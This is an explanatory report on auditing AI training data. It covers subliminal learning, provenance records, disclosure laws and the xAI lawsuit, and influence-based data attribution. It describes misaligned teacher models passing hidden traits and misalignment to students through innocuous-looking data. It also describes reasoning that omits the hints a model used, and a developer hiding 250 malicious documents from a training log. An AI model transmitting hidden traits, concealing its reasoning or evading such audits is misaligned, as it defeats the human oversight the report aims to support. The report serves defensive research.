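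A collection that differs by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations on three measurements scores √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. The full formula adjusts for correlations, so two measurements of the same lack of variety don't count twice.

In small experiments on English text, the score ranked collections fairly well by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a held-out family of models. Legal documents, clinical notes and code are naturally repetitive, so each needs its own threshold. A simple method of setting the thresholds produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, so the researchers had to use a more careful one.

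An auditor can't learn from the score which model wrote the text or what that model was like. For the K2 models, whose developers already disclose that they used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, that information would be more useful than the score.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The character of the generator model matters because a student model can pick up traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe it in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, went like this:

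1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers that remain.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Someone who read all of this data would see only lists of numbers. The agent that Egler and colleagues tested also struggled with a dataset of this kind when it had no other information.

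More complicated traits can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models picked up both skills, such as counting letters, and habits that appear only under certain conditions, although they didn't match their teachers.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) state it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem requires that both models started from the same weights and that the teacher's output reflects the change in its weights at all.

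A toy model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose both start at zero, and that

owl preference = 3a + b

number output = a + 2b

Training the teacher to like owls moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the preference, so a rises by 3 and b by 1. The teacher's owl preference is now 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. Its number output has also shifted, to 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, although nobody trained it to write different numbers.

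The student starts at zero and sees only the number output. To get closer to 5, it moves each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the numbers. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 and b by 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. The student's owl preference is now 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. In general,

gain in preference = step size × (shift in the teacher's output)²

and a square can't be negative, so the student's preference can't fall.

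This works only because each weight has the same effect in both models. If the student started from a different model, its owl preference might be 2a − b instead. The same step would then change it by 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the preference would not transfer.

The guarantee covers only the first step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, doesn't extend to a whole training run, in which the teacher may have moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. About 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The student recognised 55% of the digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

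In language models, the effect seems to have a fairly simple mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Adding that shift to an untrained model produced much of the same preference. Adding it did nothing for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

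Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also faded when they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

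LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a much smaller model when all of its weights were trained. The dependence on the system prompt isn't entirely reassuring either, because a model could pass an auditor's tests under one prompt and still show the trait under its developer's prompt.

### Faithful paraphrases

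Developers are more likely to train a model on rewrites of ordinary text than on lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrased text, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love an animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, along with any that contained words connected with the animal. They then trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

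For dolphins and eagles, the team also used sentences that insult the animal, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The table gives the increase in the student's preference, in percentage points, compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite animal:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
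| Owl | 3.6 | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

The figure for owls could be chance, and the figures for elephants and wolves are small. But the dolphin result is striking, because the student's preference for dolphins rose after training on thousands of insults about them. Repetition of the word "dolphin" doesn't explain the rise, because when the teacher had no favourite animal, the student's preference barely changed after training on the same insults, from 31.8% to 34.4%.

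A third model flagged up to about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it checked as unfaithful. The researchers inspected these and found nine in which the teacher had softened or reversed an insult. They did no wider human check, so a few subtle hints may have survived. The experiment also covered only one model and one harmless kind of trait. Still, a reviewer who compared each paraphrase with its original would have approved nearly all of them. The researchers suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generator model for unwanted traits. Testing the generator seems sensible, since asking a model about dolphins is much easier than finding dolphins in its paraphrases. However, the auditor still has to think of the trait to test for it.

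### Transfer between model families

If traits passed only between copies of the same model, a developer could avoid the problem by using a generator from another family. In the original owl experiment, the preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, but more recent results are mixed.

Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student, whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher:

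| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

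Transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker. Exceptions include a 61-point gain between two Pythia models with different initial weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token instead of from its text, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

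Ordinary language may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite research in which traits passed between models through text on many subjects. They also found that a selection from existing data can carry a trait to a different model. A curator model that writes nothing might therefore still pass on a trait through the data it selects.

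It's still uncertain how much would pass between large commercial models from different families under realistic training. Tang and colleagues made most of their detailed measurements on a model with 160 million parameters, and nearly all of them concern animals. It's also not obvious which models count as the same. A company's next model may count as different if its pretraining starts from new random weights, even if it has the same name and the old model wrote much of its data.

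### Recovering a trait that nobody can read

A trait can be invisible to a reader and still be recoverable from the data. Hu and colleagues looked for the instruction that would make a model most likely to write a given dataset. If x is a question, y the answer in the data and s a possible instruction, the method looks for the s that minimises

average of −log p(y | x, s)

In theory, the best choice is the instruction the teacher had. The researchers tested their method on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and in 18 of 20 runs it produced a readable instruction that named the right animal. One instruction for the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When GPT-5.4-mini was instead shown examples from the data and asked to propose instructions over many rounds, it named the animal in none of the 20 runs. One of its proposals for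 the cat data described a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which is what most people would conclude from reading the numbers.

Egan and colleagues examine changes in the weights instead. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then look for a change that is nearly the same every time. This common change should reflect a trait of the teacher, because what the model learns about each task should vary between datasets. Exaggerating the change makes the model mention the trait in answers to unrelated questions, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

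In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the trait and could suppress it with little effect on the model's performance on other tasks. But the calculation always produces some common change, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person still has to judge whether that change means anything. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher, and an auditor can't assemble those without knowing which model generated which data.

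## Provenance records and disclosure rules

A provenance record preserves information such as which model wrote a piece of data. A developer can record this with almost no effort while the model is writing, but it may be impossible to find out afterwards, because nothing in a faithful paraphrase or a list of numbers identifies the model that wrote it. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish a small part of what a good record would contain.

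### What the record has to contain

The record for a document that a person chose might need only a name, a date and a reason. A model's decision depends on its exact version, its instructions, a random draw and often a numerical threshold. A developer can change any of these without leaving an obvious trace in the data.

A record for a single task might look like the one below. The task is the invented question about shrinking a language model, which a system like the one Kulikov and colleagues built would accept in its third round, and the other details are also invented. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

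| Field | Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Research paper, second version, downloaded 3 March, with fingerprint | Check the reference answer and the licence |
| Generator | Exact model version, with fingerprint of its weights | Test the model for traits it might pass on |
| Prompt | Full instructions, version 14 | Look for a stray example or a slanted request |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.8, random seed 77103 | Try to produce the same question again |
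| Output | Question, reference answer and marking scheme | Compare them with the rerun and the training file |
| Scores | Small model 0.30, 0.50, 0.40; large model 0.70, 0.80, 0.75; version of the judge | Mark the same answers with a different judge |
| Rule | Large model at least 0.65, small model below 0.50, difference at least 0.20 | Confirm that 0.75 and 0.40 pass |
| Rejected drafts | Round 1 too easy (0.74); round 2 too hard (0.20 for the large model) | See what the rule removes |
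| Data policy | Version 6, with the test results that led the agent to replace version 5 | Find out what the agent was optimising |
| People | Who approved the sources and thresholds, and when | Know whom to ask |
| Use | Training run B, seen twice | Connect the task to a finished model |

The record includes the seed because a model picks each token by a weighted random draw, and the seed makes those draws repeatable. Even with the same seed, weights and software, the model may not write the same question again, because computers round their arithmetic and the order of additions can change the result. In the standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Chips that handle many requests together don't always add in the same order. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and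 so change the rest of the text. The developer therefore has to keep the output as well as the record of how it was generated.

Rejected items matter because a filter's mistakes are mostly in what it removes. Someone with only the finished FineWeb-Edu collection could notice that it contains very little African American Language, but not whether a filter took it out or the developer never collected it. Keeping this part of the record is cheap. At 100 bytes for each document's fingerprint, score and filter version, the 7.75 billion web documents in the K2 pool would need

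7.75 billion × 100 bytes = 775 gigabytes

which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing the rejected text itself takes far more space, and for some of it, such as illegal images, the developer should keep only the fingerprint.

An agent that runs the curation loop may change the data policy after every round of tests, so each item's record also needs to identify the policy in force when the item entered the dataset. Kang and colleagues kept their agents' scripts, datasets and results, so this is practical at least in an experiment.

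Companies seem to have been much less systematic when Kapania and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2024. Interviewees struggled to say what made synthetic data good, which makes it hard to fill in a field for the acceptance rule. The researchers had hoped to collect guidance from responsible-AI experts but found that concrete best practices didn't exist yet. All the practitioners they interviewed worked in the United States, and habits may have improved since. Kapania and colleagues also cite a study of data workers at Google, who were moving from "golden" datasets labelled by people to "silver" ones generated by models, along with "super-golden" sets that experts carefully built and checked. A record that didn't distinguish silver from super-golden data would omit a distinction that the people handling the data considered important.

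### Whether automated curation is easier to audit

Models arguably make curation easier to audit. People who discard a web page rarely write down why, and asking them a year later won't recreate the decision. A program can log every decision, and an auditor can rerun it with one setting changed, such as a threshold of 2 instead of 3, and list every document for which the decision changes.

People often keep poor provenance records. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for more than 70% of datasets, and error rates exceeded 50%. A licence is one of the simplest facts in a provenance record, yet people had often failed to copy it from one website to another. A script that copied the field automatically would have done better if the first entry was correct.

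The argument is weaker for records of why data was rejected. A curator model can produce a fluent explanation for every rejection, but the explanation may have little to do with the actual cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is old by now, and people also invent reasons for their choices. But a log of a billion explanations looks convincing, and it may not be much better evidence than an annotator who can't give a reason.

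An auditor can also test a curator model's logged reasons by rerunning the model. If the logged reason for rejecting a page is "poor grammar", the auditor can correct the grammar and submit the page again. If the model still rejects it, grammar wasn't the whole reason. Nobody could do this reliably with a human reviewer, who would remember the page. The auditor should put more weight on a few hundred such tests than on the logged reasons.

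The log may also go unread. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also measured code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, and found that the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for code with signs of it.

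That doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are doing less. If the total amount of code grew as fast as the median contributor's, the number of comments on code without signs of AI changed by a factor of about

2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

so reviewers may be writing somewhat more comments than before and spreading them over almost three times as much code. The calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different groups of contributions. Code review isn't data review either, though the data policies that agents write are code.

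Replay also requires the old models. A developer that used another company's model over the internet never had the weights, and the owner may have withdrawn the model by the time an auditor asks for it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. If other developers did the same and let auditors run the models, many curator models would be available for replay. The auditor may also need the older models that wrote the generator's training data.

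Automated curation can be easier to audit than human curation, especially when an auditor wants to know which rule removed a document, but only if the developer has kept everything needed to run the rule again. A company that logs only the accepted data and a one-sentence explanation for each item gets little of this benefit.

### Proving that the record matches the model

Even a complete and accurate log only describes a dataset, so an auditor still has to know that the developer trained the model on that dataset and not on a dirtier one.

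*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data", which a developer can use to show an auditor what data a model was trained on. The developer gives the auditor the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the listed data, and check whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, allowing for rounding differences.

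Repeating the whole run would cost as much as training the model, so the auditor would repeat a sample. Suppose there are 1,000 segments and the auditor reruns 20 at random, for about 2% of the original compute. If the developer lied about 100 of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the developer lied about only one, the chance is 2%.

Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes less computation. A model temporarily overfits to the data it was just trained on, so a checkpoint should predict the most recent data unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data that was never used. The check is better at exposing false entries than at finding missing ones. A developer who trained on everything in the log, plus 250 malicious documents left out of it, could easily pass.

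An author or artist with no access to the log will find it harder to prove that a model was trained on their work. A model may predict a book's text easily because it was trained on the book or because the text is simply predictable. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that tests of this kind can't give a trustworthy false-alarm rate, because nobody can retrain the model without the book to compare. They suggest planting random text instead. An author writes 1,000 random sentences, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest private. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, the chance that it assigns that sentence the highest probability of all 1,000 is one in 1,000.

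Automated curation may defeat this method. If a generator model paraphrases the author's page before training, the random sentence will probably disappear while the ideas remain. The developer's provenance record would then be the only practical way to link the finished model to the author.

### Testing the people responsible

A log can also be complete and accurate even if nobody at the company that made it understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this by having an independent auditor pick a piece of research work, such as the addition of a new dataset, and question the staff responsible at short notice. They suggest limiting the meeting to about 90 minutes. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

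For any question about the following subjects, at least one person in the room would have to show a thorough understanding:

- the design, including which datasets the team used
- how the important parts of the software behave
- the process, including what the team decided and what it gave up in return

The team would need to know the main results and any anomalies well, but wouldn't have to explain the deeper causes of a model's behaviour, which the whole field understands poorly. The team must already have had this knowledge when it approved the work.

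The edit that removed deductions for errors from Kulikov and colleagues' marking schemes is a good test case for a comprehension audit. Someone would have to know that a program had made the edit, explain why, and say what happened to questions where a confident error should reduce the mark. A team that had only watched the acceptance rate rise would struggle to answer.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team could demonstrate the missing understanding. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release and have to roll back affected systems. Staff should face no discipline, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5%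 would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues accept data review by a capable model as an extra control but not as a replacement for the meeting, because they argue that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate alone. They also endorse a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They consider approval meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work.

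This argument concerns the burden of proof and doesn't establish that people would find more faults. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than machine-learning researchers at predicting the side effects of training data, and a team could pass the audit with a dataset that transmits a hidden trait through subliminal learning. The audit would test whether anyone at the company can answer for the decision. Shared blind spots between auditor and curator models are another reason to want a person who understands the process. But no AI company has piloted the idea, and its grading standards are untested. Bodkin and colleagues admit that competing companies might also weaken the audits to save time.

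### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover. They must describe their datasets' sources or owners, purpose, size and kinds of data. They must disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes protected intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also give the collection period and the date of first use, and say whether and why they cleaned or processed the data and whether they used synthetic data. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

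In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name any commercially available model that generated synthetic data for training and describe any other model they used for this. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

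The form requires much less information about models that select data. Its section on synthetic data excludes models that clean or enrich data, and its section on removing illegal content excludes selection meant to make a model more capable. The main exception is that a provider that used only part of a large public dataset should indicate its general approach to choosing that part. The Commission left these gaps deliberately, writing that it struck a balance that preserves commercially sensitive information, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

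Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to what an auditor would want. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires developers to have data management practices that cover design choices, the origin of the data, steps such as labelling and cleaning, and possible biases. These duties apply whether a person or a model did the labelling. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

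| | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary | EU Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI available to Californians | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
| Main reader | The public | The public | Regulators |
| Models that write data | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Names or descriptions of the models | Origin of the data |
| Models that select data | Whether and why the developer processed the data | General approach, for parts of large public datasets | Preparation steps and design choices |
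| Start | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called training datasets trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that forcing a company to reveal them would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

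In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

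xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail California wants, which no one yet knows. Before the ruling, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures without suing. If the state accepts those disclosures, xAI will have a hard time arguing that compliance would destroy valuable secrets. But they are so general that they mostly show that vague compliance is harmless. xAI's claim would be stronger if California required a detailed account of how developers choose their data.

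### What one published summary reveals

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed EU form for one of the most capable models on the market. An auditor would want to know what the data contained, why it was included, how it affected the model, and whether anyone can change that effect.

OpenAI has partly disclosed what its training data contained. The data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Sources include Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, data from partners, and work by experienced professionals. But "more than 10 trillion" is the highest range on the disclosure form, so OpenAI would give the same answer for 11 trillion tokens as for 100 trillion. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the data was synthetic. Where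 the form asks for the names of the most important websites, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources". When asked whether it had licensed data commercially, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" and added a third box, "other".

The entry on synthetic data may be the most useful one for an auditor. OpenAI says it used its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", along with unnamed internal and third-party models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are the two that overused the word "goblin", so an auditor knows at least one habit to test for in GPT-6 Astra. The entry would be more useful if it listed which data each model wrote.

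OpenAI gives only general reasons for including the data. It filtered for "quality and safety" and generated data where specialised examples were scarce. It doesn't say what counted as quality, which model judged it or what the filters removed. It also doesn't describe how any of the data affected the model or any way to correct an effect after training, although website owners can block its crawler and users can opt out of having their conversations used.

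OpenAI published even less for California. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset or generator model. AB 2013 requires developers to state why they process their data, and OpenAI gives only the generic reason that it does so "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models".

OpenAI's summary is fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the European summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that it thinks need one but don't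 have one. These are a research group's judgements, and the AI Office, which is reportedly investigating, may be more lenient.

The only models with an A+ in both columns are Baguettotron and Monad, small models that the French company Pleias trained on a synthetic dataset anyone can download. Heavy use of synthetic data evidently doesn't prevent good documentation, though a small company that publishes its data has fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI does.

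Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators, also suggests that openness has declined. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index added companies and changed some indicators. Training data was among the most opaque subjects.

Public summaries also rely on the developer's honesty, since the AI Office doesn't check them work by work. Even a court may have trouble getting full disclosure. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed training on only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others.

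### Reasons and trade secrets

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even if every developer filled in these forms completely, this wouldn't produce accountability, because a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why anything is in it or how someone could object. For example, he notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these programs decide which pages to visit first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language institutions. Orr also objects that developers usually write their documentation afterwards, turning a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account in which no other choice seems possible.

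Automated curation could answer part of this objection, because a log written during the work preserves failed attempts and abandoned policies that a later account would leave out. The log might show that an agent tried six filters and kept the one with the best test score. That is a reason of a sort, and a critic could dispute the choice of test. But the log would not explain why the company cared about that test, which is a decision for people to defend.

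Developers reply that their reasons are the most valuable thing they have. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but the filters and proportions that turn it into a good model may have taken hundreds of training runs to find. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what to collect. This is a fair objection to publishing curation methods in full, but a much weaker one to showing them to an auditor who must keep them confidential. The AI Act already requires providers of most general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their curation methods, and to give it to the AI Office on request. California's SB 53, a safety law for the largest AI developers, instead lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish under it, as Sokhansanj notes.

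Fingerprints could make confidential access more trustworthy. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its whole provenance log on the day it releases a model, without revealing the log's contents. If an investigator later obtained the log, a matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had edited it since the release, though not that it was accurate to begin with.

A drawback of confidential audits is that they limit who can look. Because FineWeb-Edu's developers had released its classifier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could test it without needing anyone's permission, and they showed that it gives higher scores to text in an encyclopaedic style. People outside OpenAI can't run that experiment on the filters behind GPT-6 Astra.

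## Tracing behaviour to data and correcting it

A provenance record shows where a training item came from, but not how it affected the model. Data attribution estimates how much particular items contributed to a particular behaviour. The most direct method is to delete an item, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this for each of billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers try to predict the result from a single training run.

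### The influence function

Give every training item i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the item counts normally and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Then turn the behaviour into a number f, such as the model's loss on one bad answer. A low loss means that the model finds the answer likely. The influence function measures how f responds to a tiny change in one weight and extrapolates to removing the item altogether. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the estimate as

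f(w) ≈ f(all weights 1) + sum over i of (∂f/∂wᵢ) × (wᵢ − 1)

For a model simple enough to have a single best solution, this gives a formula:

change in f after removing item i ≈ g_f · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

- gᵢ is the gradient for the item, a list of how fast the loss on it rises as each of the model's parameters rises.
- g_f is the same list for the behaviour.
- H is the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move once the item stops pulling on them.

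If the result is positive, removing the item makes the bad answer less likely, so the item encouraged it.

A model with one parameter that predicts a single number, with half the squared error as its loss, learns the average of its training data. Trained on 1, 2 and 9, it learns 4. The gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and each item adds 1 to the curvature, for a total of 3. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the parameter by −5 ÷ 3 ≈ −1.67. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5. The estimate is a third too small because removing one item in three isn't a small change. With 1,000 items, it would be only 0.1% too small.

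### Making it work for large models

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries, which no computer can store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply the method to language models of at least 810 million parameters, and it went up to 52 billion. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact part has 256 trillion entries, and the two tables have 32 million between them. *Usable XAI* (2024) writes out the resulting formula:

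sum over layers of g_f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · gᵢ

G is the approximate curvature of the layer. The small number λ, called damping, keeps the result from becoming extremely large in directions where the curvature is almost zero.

The formula still assumes that training settled into a single best solution, which doesn't happen with large models. Newer methods avoid that assumption by following the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every update to calculate the exact derivative. SOURCE does something similar with a few saved checkpoints. AdamW-influence also follows the run and accounts for how the standard training algorithm scales each update. TrackStar instead compresses the gradients so that a developer can store and reuse them for many questions.

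### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers test these methods by removing items, training again and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that the method put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared predictions with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed one training sequence at a time, and also tested the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3:

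| Method | GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, Liu and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, Liu and colleagues | Time on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | too large to run | – |
| AdamW-influence | – | 0.85 | 0.63 (compressed) | 3 minutes |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | too large to run | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 6 minutes |

The two GPT-2 columns differ a lot, perhaps because Liu and colleagues trained for only 16 updates. They also timed a tiny job, scoring 64 questions against 512 short sequences on one GPU. Ilyas and Engstrom report a correlation of 0.97 for MAGIC on a two-billion-parameter model when they dropped random 1% subsets of its instruction data, while the older methods they tried did no better than guessing.

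MAGIC is accurate partly because it keeps the data order and starting weights fixed and predicts how one particular model would have changed if its training data had been different. Training again on the same data in a different order produces a different model, and no attribution method can explain that difference from the data. MAGIC's prediction is what an auditor investigating a particular model needs, but it requires replaying the training run. An auditor with only the finished weights has to use the less accurate methods.

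Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters at 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second, using four GPUs. At that rate, scoring a pretraining set as large as the K2 flagship's would take

15.1 trillion ÷ (5.6 × 512) ≈ 5.3 billion seconds ≈ 167 years

or about 24 days on 10,000 GPUs, if the work divided perfectly. A large developer could afford that for a serious fault. But nobody checked the accuracy at that size, and the trend from GPT-2 to OLMo-3 isn't encouraging.

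Attribution can still be useful when the exact order is unreliable. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology with possible military uses. They then removed the tenth of the tokens that MAGIC rated most influential and trained again. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random tenth. To trace behaviour that has no single correct answer, they have the model answer a prompt many times, have a judge model score how bad the behaviour in each answer is, and use the scores to define f. Filtering the data this way reduced emergent misalignment about as well as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful text, and sometimes better.

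An auditor has reason to be careful with these scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates only weakly predict what happens when developers delete or reweight the items. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company accused of training on a harmful dataset could run five methods and publish only the result that cleared it. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing any results, and retrain the model without the suspect items when that is affordable.

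### Following a fault back through two models

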